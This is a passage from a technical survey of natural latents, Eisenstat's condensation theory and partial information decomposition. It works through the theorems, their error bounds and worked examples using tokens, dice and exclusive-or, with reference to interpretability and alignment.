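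Exact conditions are too strict for real data. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes that Gács–Körner common information is discontinuous. It is 1 if two bits are always equal, but drops to 0 if they differ one time in a million. The approximate conditions avoid this problem because H(X₁ | X₂) is only about 0.00002 bits in the second case, so X₁ is still a natural latent for most purposes.

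When the noise is larger, grouping the observations often helps. One roll of a die gives little information about its bias, but Wentworth and Lorell point out that the first 500 rolls and the second 500 give about the same estimate, so the bias is an approximate natural latent over those two groups. Similarly, suppose each token independently indicates the wrong topic one time in ten. A single token leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the topic, while a group of nine leaves about 0.01 bits at most, because the majority is wrong less than one time in a thousand.

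Grouping only works if there are many observations of the same hidden quantity. With just two noisy readings, it may be reasonable to include the quantity behind them in a model, but another agent that makes the same predictions could use a latent that doesn't determine that quantity.

### Does a noisy natural latent imply a deterministic one?

Suppose a bathroom mirror is clear when the room is cold and foggy when it is warm, and people get goose pimples at about the temperatures where the mirror is clear. Given the temperature, the mirror and the skin are roughly independent, and given the mirror, the skin adds little information about the temperature. So temperature is approximately a stochastic natural latent. It is not a deterministic one, because neither observation reveals the exact temperature. But whether the temperature is above the fogging point is a deterministic natural latent,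 and it keeps the information about temperature that is relevant to the mirror and the skin. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* uses a similar example.

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that one can always extract a deterministic latent from a stochastic one, with an error not much larger than that of the original. This matters because the theorem is weaker for stochastic latents. Alice's latent may contain a private coin flip, and Bob's latent need not determine the result. The theorem can guarantee only that Bob's latent includes everything Alice's reveals about the observations.

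With exact conditions the conjecture is easy to prove, since the label of the connected network already gives a deterministic latent. For approximate conditions, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in 2025, with errors at most about nine times as large. Their post now opens with a notice that one step was invalid and that they couldn't repair it. In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof, which he developed with the help of language models and checked with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. For two variables with finitely many values, it shows that there is always a function Γ of the observations such that

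I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)],

where Λ is any latent and C is the same number in every case. The first proof had C = 1,771. Other contributors have since reported a proof with C = 96 and versions for more than two observed variables. They also report that C can't be lower than about 1.95.

The conjecture is true, but the proven constant, C = 96, is still too large for most uses. If two variables have 1 bit of mutual information, a constant latent has a total error of 1 bit. The theorem's bound is below 1 bit only when the errors of the stochastic latent add up to less than about 0.01 bits.

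### Agents that almost agree

The translation theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the observed variables. Real agents make similar predictions at best, and similarity is not always enough for the theorem's conclusion to hold.

Suppose Alice is certain that two observed strings will both be blank. Bob agrees, except that he gives a probability of one in a thousand to a malfunction that would fill each string with 10,000 independent random bits. If Alice is right, Bob's expected log loss is only 0.0014 bits higher than hers. Let Alice's latent be the content of the first string, which is constant in her model and so satisfies the mediation and redundancy conditions exactly. Let Bob's latent be whether a malfunction happened, which satisfies mediation exactly in his model. In that model, knowing Bob's latent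 still leaves an average of 10 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, because a one-in-a-thousand malfunction would leave 10,000. With longer strings, this uncertainty grows without limit, while the difference in log loss stays the same.

Such cases require a rare event with enormous entropy, so they may not matter much in practice. Still, the theorem gives no guarantee for a human and a far more capable AI system whose predictions are similar but not identical. A version of the theory based on program length instead of probability may avoid the problem.

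### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Natural latents are the mathematical core of the natural abstraction hypothesis, a broader empirical claim that the world permits small summaries of complicated systems and that many different minds learn the same ones. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner of the research behind the hypothesis, separates two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system carry.

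Some of their criticisms concern earlier theorems, which dealt with information that survives over an infinite distance. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theory of useful abstractions has to work at finite distances. They also object that several claims had only rough proof sketches. The 2025 theorem largely meets both objections, since it applies to as few as two variables and has a short proof with explicit error bounds.

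Other criticisms still stand, including that the result depends on how one divides the world into variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles that are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. The two positions share information, but the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them, which describe the system just as legitimately in physics, may share none. Similarly, two bits that are always equal share information, but if one instead records the first bit and whether the second matches it, the second variable is constant and so shares no information with the first.

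Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide what they observe into variables, and they usually picture these variables as separate in space or time. This is reasonable for a gas, because its distant regions all have the same temperature. Positions in a text provide a similar division for a language model. There is no obvious equivalent within a layer, because neurons are only one of many coordinate systems for the same activations.

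Chan, Lang and Jenner also point out that information theory ignores how hard a function is to compute. Interpretability, however, requires a translation that someone can find and carry out. A one-way permutation scrambles a message so that nobody can feasibly unscramble it, although the scrambled version determines the original. If Bob's latent is Alice's latent scrambled in this way, each is a function of the other and the theorem holds, but Bob's latent is useless to her.

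No theorem shows that training produces natural latents either, but Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect it. A system that has to pass predictions through a narrow channel should tend towards the smallest mediator, and a system that must not depend too much on any single input should track information that many inputs carry. These reasons are plausible, but the bottleneck experiments showed how hard it is to establish even that ordinary training compresses.

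### Shared concepts or shared data?

The empirical case for universality is that different learners seem to converge on similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell note that children learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already share candidate meanings with adults. Neural networks also seem to contain concepts that people recognize, and researchers can sometimes merge networks or match their internal representations. Chan, Lang and Jenner collected more mixed evidence. Different image networks often learn similar features, but some features appear in only one network. Training runs of the language model BERT generalized differently on later tasks, and small networks trained on the same algebra problem learned different representations, even with the same architecture and order of data.

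The convergence that does occur may have a simpler cause. Image models learn from photographs that people chose to take, with cameras built for human eyes, and language models learn from text that people wrote. Both kinds of data reflect human categories, so a model can acquire the concept of a car from how people photograph and discuss cars. Networks that people merge also usually descend from the same base model. Similar architectures and training methods could also push models towards the same solutions.

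This objection applies to the hypothesis, not the theorem, which concerns agents that already predict the same observations. Models trained on similar human data nearly meet that condition, so one would expect them to converge whether their concepts come from the world or from the people who recorded it. A more informative test would compare systems whose data come from different instruments and scales, such as protein structures and street photographs, though people would still have chosen what to measure. The source of the convergence may matter little for interpreting current language models, since their data are human, but it matters more for predictions about systems that gather their own data.

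### One latent for everything shared

A natural latent also has no internal divisions. Every patch of a rotating gear reveals both its speed and its temperature, so a natural latent over the patches contains both. Two different mixtures of speed and temperature that together contain the same information would satisfy the same conditions. Chan, Lang and Jenner observe that the mathematics defines all the redundant information at once, without separating it into individual abstractions. The uniqueness theorem doesn't separate it either, because it identifies latents only up to relabelling. For the same reason, the information bottleneck doesn't depend on how a layer divides its information.

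Information that only some of the variables share causes a different problem. Suppose a text has ten tokens with a common topic, and the first two also share a subtopic that takes 1 bit to state. The topic alone doesn't mediate, because the first two tokens still share that bit once the topic is known. Adding the subtopic restores mediation but breaks redundancy, since it can't be inferred from the other eight tokens. So the ten tokens have no exact natural latent, although the topic and the subtopic are both good concepts. Describing them takes several latents, each with its own scope, as in condensation.

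## Condensation: filing each piece of information under the variables it concerns

The ten tokens in the last example had no exact natural latent because the subtopic concerned only the first two. Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation handles such cases by giving every latent a scope, the set of observed variables that it helps to determine. The topic's scope is all ten tokens, and the subtopic's is the first two. A description is good if people can answer questions about any of the variables without reading much more information than the answers contain.

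In *Condensation*, Demski imagines an information desk where clerks answer visitors' questions from a library of reference notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched, ignoring shelf space and the clerk's mental effort. Visitors must be able to ask several questions together, because keeping differential equations in a separate notebook reduces the text fetched only for someone who needs both of the notebooks that rely on it.

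### What it costs to answer a question

Each non-empty set S of observed variables has one latent, Y_S, and S is that latent's scope. Three tokens have seven possible scopes, though usually many of the latents are constants that hold no information. The only rule is that the latents whose scopes contain a variable must together determine it. Storing the topic alone would break this rule, because "animals" doesn't distinguish "cat" from "dog".

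A question is a set A of observed variables whose values someone wants to know. To answer it, one reads every latent whose scope overlaps A. The simple score adds up their entropies:

simple score of A = Σ H(Y_S), over every S that overlaps A.

These latents determine the variables in A, so the score can't be lower than H(X_A), the joint entropy of those variables.

Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, scored three ways of filing the three-token data: the raw tokens, the topic filed under all three tokens, and the topic filed under tokens 2 and 3 only. The table adds the serial number and the match bit, two alternatives from earlier. All figures are in bits.

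| What is stored, and where | Token 1 | Tokens 1 and 2 | Tokens 1 and 3 | Tokens 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound (joint entropy) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Each raw token under itself | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic under all three tokens, identity bits under their own tokens | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic under tokens 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| One serial number under all three tokens | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
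| Match bit instead of the first identity bit | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Answering a question about tokens 1 and 2 from the raw tokens requires reading 2 + 2 = 4 bits, because both tokens contain the topic. If the topic is filed under all three tokens, the question takes one bit for the topic and two identity bits, for a total of 3, the lowest possible score. If the topic is filed only under tokens 2 and 3, the first token's latent must hold the whole token, including the topic, so that the token can be reconstructed. The question then takes 2 bits for the first token, 1 for the topic and 1 for the second token's identity, for a total of 4.

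The serial number and the match bit were difficult to rule out before because both filings, like the topic and identity bits, take only 4 bits to store and have zero total correlation. But recovering a single token from the serial number requires reading all of it. With the match bit, recovering the first token also requires the second token's identity bit, so that bit's scope grows to tokens 1 and 2. Answering a question about token 1 alone then requires reading 3 bits instead of 2.

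### The conditioned score

The simple score treats each latent as if the reader had to decode it alone. But whoever reads a latent also reads all the latents above it, meaning those whose scopes contain its scope and at least one more variable, since they overlap the question too. The code for the lower latent can therefore rely on the ones above. The conditioned score takes this into account:

conditioned score of A = Σ H(Y_S | all latents above Y_S), over every S that overlaps A.

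This matters if, for example, there are two animal words but four tool words. Suppose a token's own latent is the position of its word in its topic's list. Positions 1 and 2 occur under both topics and are more common than 3 and 4, so the latent has an entropy of 1.81 bits. Once the topic is known, its entropy is 1 bit for animals and 2 bits for tools, or 1.5 bits on average. A question about one token then has a simple score of 2.81 and a conditioned score of 2.5, which equals the token's entropy.

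The scores always satisfy

H(X_A) ≤ conditioned score ≤ simple score.

Eisenstat calls a condensation "perfect" if its conditioned score equals the joint entropy for every question, and "simply perfect" if its simple score does too.

Some kinds of duplication don't raise the conditioned score. Suppose the topic is stored under all three tokens and each token is also stored in full under itself. For tokens 1 and 2, the simple score is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, but the conditioned score is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, because the code for each token can leave out the topic. Repeating information in two latents raises the conditioned score only if no latent that covers both scopes already holds that information.

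### Where extra bits come from

The gap between the conditioned score and the joint entropy has two parts, neither of which can be negative. Let Y_A stand for all the latents that one reads to answer question A. Since they determine X_A, their joint entropy is H(X_A) + H(Y_A | X_A), so

conditioned score − H(X_A) = [Σ H(Y_S | latents above) − H(Y_A)] + H(Y_A | X_A).

The term in brackets is the dependence among the latents that the latents above them don't explain. The last term is the randomness left in the latents after one observes the variables in the question.

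For the question about tokens 1 and 2, the raw tokens and the topic under the wrong scope each have a gap of 1 bit, all of it unexplained dependence, because two latents hold the topic. The serial number also has a gap of 1 bit, but all of it is leftover randomness, because the serial number includes the third token's identity bit, which can't be determined from tokens 1 and 2.

The score has two terms, which correspond to the two senses of redundancy described earlier. The first penalizes duplicated information, and the second penalizes latents to the extent that they can't be recovered from the data.

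### When a perfect condensation exists

A perfect condensation has no gap for any question. For questions about a single variable, this means that each observed variable determines every latent whose scope contains it. For the question about all the variables, it means that each latent, given the latents above it, is independent of all the others except those whose scopes lie inside its own. These two conditions are also sufficient, since they make both terms zero for every other question.

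The first condition and the rule for rebuilding variables together make each observed variable equivalent to the latents that concern it. The first token, for instance, determines the topic and its own identity bit, and can be rebuilt from them. The ten tokens with a subtopic also have a perfect condensation if the first two tokens each reveal the subtopic. Its latents are the topic, filed under all ten tokens; the subtopic, filed under the first two; and what remains of each token, filed under that token.

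A perfect condensation gives the lowest possible score for every question at once, so it doesn't matter which questions people ask most often. When no perfect condensation exists, lowering the score for one question can raise it for another, and the best filing may depend on how often people ask each question.

### The agreement theorem

Eisenstat's main result is an objectivity theorem about two people who condense the same observed variables, with the same probabilities, into different latents Y and Z. If both condensations are perfect, then for every scope S, the Y latents at or above S and the Z latents at or above S determine each other.

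The proof extends the argument that a mediator determines a redundant latent. Suppose S is tokens 1 and 2, and R is all the Z latents whose scopes contain both. Each token alone determines R, because Z is perfect. The Y latents that concern token 1 determine that token, so they also determine R, and so do the Y latents that concern token 2. Because Y is perfect, these two groups are independent given the latents they share, which are exactly the Y latents whose scopes contain both tokens. The shared latents therefore mediate between two groups that each determine R, so they must determine R too. A larger scope requires repeating the step for each additional variable.

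The agreement is cumulative. It holds for all the latents at and above a scope taken together, but not for each latent separately. Suppose one person's latent for the first token distinguishes "cat or hammer" from "dog or saw", while another's distinguishes "cat or saw" from "dog or hammer". Both filings are perfect. Neither latent alone gives any information about the other, but once the topic is known, each determines the other. The two people therefore agree about the topic, and about the topic together with the first token's latent, but not about that latent alone.

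Eisenstat also proved an approximate version for condensations that are not perfect. It bounds the uncertainty about one person's latents given a chosen set of the other's, and the bound grows with the dependence that the latents above leave unexplained. The chosen set can be somewhat larger than just the scopes at or above S, to allow for information that may have leaked into neighbouring scopes. *Research directions in condensation* cites this result as Theorem 6.8 and Kirchner cites it as 5.8, because theorem numbers differ between versions of the paper.

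According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory relies too much on there being one correct way to represent the world, and would rather explain what different agents have in common without assuming one. Demski adds that the mathematics does not reflect this preference, because under its conditions there is a correct set of latents, up to equivalence.

### Converting to and from natural latents

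A natural latent can be turned into a condensation directly. File the latent Λ under all the observed variables, file each observed variable under itself, and leave the other latents constant. For any question A,

conditioned score = H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ)
≤ H(Λ) + H(X_A | Λ) + ε_med
= H(X_A) + H(Λ | X_A) + ε_med
≤ H(X_A) + ε_red + ε_med,

where the sum runs over the variables in A. The second line uses the mediation condition, and the last uses the deterministic redundancy condition. If each error is at most ε, the gap is at most 2ε for every question. An exact natural latent gives a perfect condensation.

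Conversely, suppose a condensation has a gap of at most ε for every question, and let Λ be all the latents whose scopes contain at least two observed variables. Every other latent concerns only one variable, so Λ accounts for nearly all the dependence between the variables, with a mediation error of at most ε. If one observed variable is missing, every latent in Λ still concerns at least one of the remaining variables, so those variables determine Λ with at most ε bits of uncertainty.

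This gives redundancy only in the weak sense, where all the other variables may be needed to recover Λ. In the ten-token text, Λ consists of the topic and the subtopic. Any nine tokens reveal both, but the last token alone doesn't reveal the subtopic.

To get a strong natural latent, we have to consider only variables with no finer structure among them. The topic is a strong natural latent for tokens 3 to 10, and the topic and subtopic together are one for tokens 1 and 2. A single condensation can therefore contain many natural latents for different groups of variables.

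The uniqueness of natural latents is a special case of the agreement theorem. If we convert two exact natural latents for the same variables into condensations, each latent is filed under all the variables, with nothing above it, so by the theorem each determines the other.

Clustered data show what the extra latents add. Imagine 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two groups. The clusters in a group have nearby centres, and all four have the same shape, which is either round or stretched along one of two diagonals. Three models might assign the same probabilities to these points and still divide the information very differently:

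- An autoregressive model generates each point from the points before it. New randomness at one point can affect all later ones, so a question about the last point requires reading everything.
- An image-style generator turns one vector of random numbers into all 36 points. That vector is a single latent, and it is efficient only for questions about nearly the whole set.
- A hierarchical model files the shape under all the points, each group's centre under its group, each cluster's centre under its cluster, and the remaining noise under single points. It scores much better on most questions.

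Even the hierarchical model isn't perfect, because one point gives only an estimate of its cluster's centre. The remaining uncertainty adds to the score of any question about a few points. The example also assumes fixed cluster membership, because a scope is a fixed set of variables. If membership changes from one sample to the next, the centre's scope must include every point that might belong to the cluster. The same problem arises in text, where a paragraph's topic can start and end at different positions in different documents.

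### Almost perfect condensation

Few real latents can be recovered exactly from any single observation in their scope. Eisenstat therefore also uses a looser standard, almost perfect condensation, which has three conditions:

- Size: there are not too many latents.
- Reconstruction: any set that includes more than m of the variables in a latent's scope reveals that latent and those above it, with at most ε bits of uncertainty.
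- Markov: take any two families of latents that include everything above their members. Once the latents in both families are known, the two families have at most ε bits of mutual information.

A latent that concerns only one variable is exempt from the second condition if m is at least 1, so it can hold noise.

In the noisy-token example, each token indicates the wrong topic one time in ten. If the topic is filed under all the tokens and each token under itself, the latents satisfy the Markov condition exactly. One token leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the topic, which is also the gap in the conditioned score for a question about one token, so the filing is not close to perfect. But nine tokens leave only about 0.0046 bits, so the filing is almost perfect with m = 8 and ε = 0.005.

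Eisenstat's own example uses a bag of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of two rolls, one from each of two dice, and each die contributes to many observations. The latents are the biases of the dice, plus one latent per observation for whatever is specific to it. For suitable numbers, this choice of latents is almost perfect, as long as no two dice contribute to nearly the same set of observations. He calls the example artificial and would like more natural ones.

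Eisenstat also asked how almost perfect condensation relates to the scores, since its conditions don't mention compression. Splitting the gap into two terms mostly answers this. If the gap for a question is at most ε, then the leftover randomness is too, so the variables in the question nearly determine every latent that concerns them. If the gap for the question about all the variables is at most ε, then so is the dependence in the Markov condition. Low conditioned scores therefore imply the last two of the three conditions, but not the limit on the number of latents.

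The converse also depends on which variables the question includes. With k latents to read, the Markov condition keeps the unexplained dependence below (k − 1)ε, but the leftover randomness is small only if the question includes more than m variables from the scope of each of those latents, or from a smaller scope inside it. A question about one noisy token doesn't meet this requirement, which is why its gap was 0.47 bits. Most of the mismatch disappears if we subtract from the score the uncertainty about latents for which the question contains too few variables.

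The agreement argument also works with these errors. Showing that the Z latents reveal a latent Y_S requires excluding each Z latent whose scope T misses part of S. The observed variables in S but outside T can be rebuilt without the unwanted latent, and they reveal Y_S if there are more than m of them. Combining the resulting sets, one at a time, leaves only Z latents with suitable scopes. If this takes five sets, the bound is five reconstruction errors plus four Markov errors, or 9ε. The first condition limits the number of latents because the errors accumulate this way.

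If T misses no more than m variables of S, this method can't exclude the latent. To avoid such near-duplicates, Eisenstat defines a condensation as well separated if, for any two scopes, at least one contains more than m variables that the other lacks, with an exception for scopes of one variable. He describes three levels of agreement:

| Condensations | What corresponds to what |
|---|---|
| Both almost perfect and well separated | One latent to one latent |
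| Both almost perfect, one well separated | One latent to one group of latents |
| Both almost perfect | A few latents determine each latent of the other |

He says theorems like these can be proved, but the survey doesn't state them in full or sketch their proofs. The one-to-one version probably needs another assumption, for example that every latent is necessary. Otherwise one condensation could include a constant latent that has no counterpart in the other.

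### Condensing a single dataset

The probabilistic theory assumes the probabilities are known, so it counts no bits for facts that never vary, such as the list of which words belong to which topic. Minimum description length counts that list once, as part of the model. In Demski's version for single datasets, programs replace random variables, and a notebook tagged with every question holds the instructions for reading the other notebooks. The list would go in that notebook, so its length would count toward every question.

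*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* gives a simpler version, in which a top program can look up other strings in a list and must output the whole dataset when run. To score a question, one deletes as many strings as possible while the program still outputs the requested data correctly, then adds up the lengths of what remains. Nobody has to tag the strings with their scopes, because the scopes follow from which strings the program needs for each question.

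For a picture of two red squares on a black background, the desired strings are the top program, a general description of a red square, one string for each particular square, and the background colour. Reading a whole square requires the top program, the general description and that square's own string, which together should be close to the shortest description of those pixels. Reading one pixel of the square requires the same three strings, so its score is poor. As with the noisy tokens, the structure helps only when a question covers enough of the scope.

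This version fails for a random sequence of bits in which 70% are ones. The intended description has a top program that records the 70%, and a separate string for each bit. A thousand such bits have an entropy of about 881 bits, but a thousand separate strings need at least one bit each, so knowing the percentage saves nothing. Grouping the bits would restore the saving, but reading a single bit would then require reading the string for its whole group. Eisenstat proposes that the top program give a probability distribution over the other strings, and that we score each string by the negative logarithm of its probability instead of its length. Each bit then adds 0.88 bits to the score on average. This repair makes the scores harder to work out by hand, and it matters little for concepts much larger than one bit.

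### Is reading the right cost?

The score measures how much information one retrieves but not how much work it takes to use it. Demski considers this a serious limit on condensation as a model of thought. Scrambling a latent with a one-way permutation, which is also a problem for natural latents, would leave every score the same. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the latents, though it limits how many bits they have to examine for a given question.

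In the comments on the essay, one contributor argued that Eisenstat's theory gives at least some evidence that different minds would organize the same problem similarly, because it proves that they do under certain conditions. A reader asked how strong this evidence was, and objected more broadly that mathematical theories of alignment tend to be too general, to depend on questionable assumptions and to leave out something essential, such as the amount of computation required. The strength of the evidence depends on how often data meet the theory's conditions, and the known examples so far are mostly constructed.

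Demski also finds the retrieval rule artificial. The advantage of the topic and identity bits depends mostly on two of the rule's assumptions: readers can ask about several variables at once, and they must read every latent whose scope overlaps the question. If readers could ask about only one token at a time, the raw tokens would score as well as the topic and identity bits, at 2 bits per question. If readers could choose what to retrieve, one could store a separate answer to each of the seven possible questions about three tokens. This would take 3 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 4 = 19 bits of storage, and each question would require reading exactly as many bits as the entropy of its answer, without any shared concept.

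As a remedy, Demski suggests counting storage as well as retrieval in the score. Counting only storage favors compressing everything together, while counting only retrieval favors storing the answers separately. With some weighting of the two, shared parts should save more than they add, as they do in a library under minimum description length. But nobody has shown that an agreement theorem holds for this alternative, and the main argument for Eisenstat's rule, for now, is that it leads to one.

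Retrieval also uses resources in some AI systems. Another commenter pointed out that systems with an external memory often store documents with tags or summaries and fetch them as needed, much like the clerks. In such a system, a low score would mean less text to fetch, and the tags might help people understand why the system fetched it.

### Finding the latents and their scopes

The theory doesn't include an algorithm for finding a good condensation. The number of possible scopes doubles with each new variable, from 7 for three tokens to 1,023 for ten and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. The number of possible questions grows equally fast, so one can't check every score for even a moderately long text. Kirchner suggests considering only scopes that match grammatical units such as noun phrases and clauses.

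Even after finding a good latent, it isn't obvious what its scope should be. Kirchner trained a small transformer on the three-token data and found that a weighted sum of its activations recovered the topic perfectly. The topic shares information with all three tokens, so mutual information gives it the correct scope. Another common method is to delete the topic from the activations and record which predictions get worse. This worsens the predictions of tokens 2 and 3 but not token 1, because the model has to predict token 1 before it has seen any word. The method therefore files the topic under only tokens 2 and 3, which is the wrong scope.

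Deletion shows which of the model's predictions depend on the topic, while mutual information shows which tokens the topic concerns. Condensation, as Eisenstat defines it, requires the second, but someone who wants to explain the model's behaviour may care more about the first.

Kirchner then computed scores for features from GPT-2, but did not test whether two descriptions with good scores agree on their latents. The claim that they do distinguishes condensation from other ways of ranking features.

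### Structure at every scale

Almost perfect condensation works best when the large latents are much larger than the small ones. In a picture of a tree, one latent might hold the tree's approximate position and another the shape of a branch. If m is small compared with the number of points on the branch, it would have to be possible to infer the whole tree's position from points on that branch alone, and it may not be. If m is larger than the branch, the tree latent's requirement is easier to meet, but the branch is too small to separate reliably from its neighbours. This trade-off matters little when the branch is much smaller than the tree, but many objects have important parts of every intermediate size.

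The number of observations can also be a poor measure of their informativeness. A hundred points close together give less information about a region's outline than a hundred scattered over it. Eisenstat therefore considers replacing the count with a condition that every part of the scope be within some distance of an observed point. He still doubts this would be enough for the colours in ordinary visual scenes.

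A random walk, which goes up or down by one at each step with equal probability, is a simple case of the problem. One can describe a walk of 1,000 steps by giving its position at step 500, then at a point within each half, and so on down to single steps. The two halves are independent given the position at step 500, so the latents satisfy the Markov condition exactly. They would also satisfy it exactly if the description started with step 520 instead.

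The two starting latents don't determine each other. The position at step 520 has an entropy of about 5.6 bits, and about 3.2 bits remain once the position at step 500 is known. Learning the rest requires smaller-scale latents near step 520 from the first description. A few latents of one description therefore approximately determine each latent of the other, but there is no reason to expect a one-to-one match.

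The Ising model of a magnet is a harder case. It is a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Near a critical temperature, the grid has large regions of aligned spins, with smaller islands inside them and islands inside those, so no scale is special. Physicists describe such systems with coarse-grained variables, such as the average spin in each block, and different schemes use different blocks. It isn't known what the agreement theorem implies about two such schemes. Eisenstat hopes the theorem can be extended to cover them, and he argues that even a match between small groups of latents would show something about the structure of the data.

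In all these examples, several observations reveal the same hidden quantity. But Demski notes that some data have no condensation that is even approximately perfect, because variables can together give information that none gives alone.

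## Synergy: information that cannot be assigned to separate parts

Synergy is information that several variables give together and none of them gives alone. The simplest example uses exclusive-or, the operation on two bits that gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits and let X₃ be their exclusive-or. Four combinations can occur, each with probability 1/4:

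| X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

X₁ and X₃ match in two rows and differ in the other two, so neither gives any information about the other. The same holds for the other pairs, but any two of the bits determine the third. The separate entropies add up to 3 bits and the joint entropy is 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit, although every pair has zero mutual information.

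A latent that can be recovered from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone must be constant, because its entropy can't exceed the mutual information between X₁ and X₂, which is zero. A filing scheme that uses only such latents therefore has nothing to file under two or more variables. It files each bit under its own variable and uses 3 bits to describe 2 bits of data.

The conditioned score also allows other arrangements, such as storing X₁ under variables 1 and 3 and X₂ under variables 2 and 3, then computing X₃ from X₁ and X₂.

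| What is stored, and where | X₁ or X₂ alone | X₃ alone | Any two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound (joint entropy) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Each bit under itself | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| X₁ under 1 and 3, X₂ under 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X₁ and X₂ both under all three | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

### Why no perfect condensation exists

Each filing requires an extra bit for some question. No cleverer filing can avoid this, because the three variables have negative interaction information:

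I(X₁; X₂; X₃) = I(X₁; X₂) − I(X₁; X₂ | X₃)
= H(X₁) + H(X₂) + H(X₃) − H(X₁, X₂) − H(X₁, X₃) − H(X₂, X₃) + H(X₁, X₂, X₃).

Some authors use the opposite sign. For the three tokens with a common topic, the value is 6 − 9 + 4 = 1 bit. For exclusive-or, it is 3 − 6 + 2 = −1 bit. X₁ and X₂ are independent, but they share one bit once X₃ is known.

Replacing each entropy in the formula with the conditioned score for the same variables shows the connection with condensation. A latent filed under X₁ alone adds its bits to one single-variable score, two pair scores and the score for all three, so it contributes 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 times its size. A latent filed under two variables contributes 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 times its size, and one filed under all three contributes 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 times its size. The formula therefore gives the number of bits filed under all three variables.

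In a perfect condensation the scores equal the entropies, so this number must equal the interaction information. For the tokens it is 1 bit, which specifies the topic. For exclusive-or it would have to be −1 bit, but a latent cannot have negative entropy, so exclusive-or has no perfect condensation.

The same calculation limits how good an imperfect filing can be. For exclusive-or, the extra bits for the three single-variable questions and for the question about all three must add up to at least 1. The second and third rows of the table both reach this minimum, so which is better depends on the questions people ask. One could also treat X₁ or X₂ as the computed bit instead of X₃. Two people could therefore have equally good filings with different latents.

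Synergy can be present even when interaction information is positive or zero. Suppose each of the three variables also includes a copy of the same additional fair bit. The copies add 1 bit to the interaction information and the exclusive-or subtracts 1, so the total is zero, as it would be for three independent variables.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced partial information decomposition (PID) in 2010 to measure redundancy and synergy separately. It divides the information that some variables, the sources, give about another variable, the target. With two sources S₁ and S₂ and a target T, there are four components: redundant information R, which either source gives; unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one source gives; and synergistic information S, which requires both. They must satisfy

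I(S₁; T) = R + U₁
I(S₂; T) = R + U₂
I(S₁, S₂; T) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives R − S, the interaction information of the two sources and the target.

| Target | I(S₁; T) | I(S₂; T) | I(S₁, S₂; T) | R | U₁ and U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bit that both sources copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 each | 0 |
| Exclusive-or of two independent bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 each | 1 |
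| Both of two independent bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | r | 1 − r each | r |

If no component can be negative, the equations determine every component in the first two rows. For exclusive-or, neither source alone gives any information, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero and the whole bit is synergy. In the last row, any r between 0 and 1 satisfies the equations. The three equations have four unknowns, so one of the components needs a separate definition.

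Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, compare several definitions of redundancy that disagree about this last row.

- Williams and Beer's measure, I_min, gives r = 1. For each value of the target, it takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about that value, then averages over values. Here each source raises the probability of the actual pair of bits from 1/4 to 1/2, which is worth 1 bit.
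- A measure based on shared exclusions gives r = 0.415. It considers what someone learns from being told only that at least one source has its actual value. This raises the probability of the actual pair from 1/4 to 1/3, and log₂(4/3) is 0.415.
- Measures with the independent identity property give r = 0. This property requires that two independent sources have no redundant information about a target that consists of exactly those two sources.

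Critics of I_min object that the two sources provide the same amount of information, but about different bits. The objection is persuasive here, and it affects synergy too, because with r = 1 the equations also give 1 bit of synergy between two independent coins.

For two sources, some measures have the independent identity property and no negative components. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) give an explicit formula for one such measure in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*. They replace S₁ with a substitute that has the same relation to T but is independent of S₂ once T is known. The redundant information is the mutual information between the substitute and S₂, which is 1, 0 and 0 bits for the three rows of the table.

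### The impossibility results

With more than two sources, PID labels each component with the smallest groups of sources that provide it. The label {1}{23} means that the information is available from source 1 alone, or from sources 2 and 3 together, but not from source 2 or source 3 alone. Williams and Beer arranged these labels in a lattice, in which the redundancy at each label includes the components at that label and below it. Three sources have 18 components but only 7 equations to determine them, and four sources have 166 components but only 15 equations.

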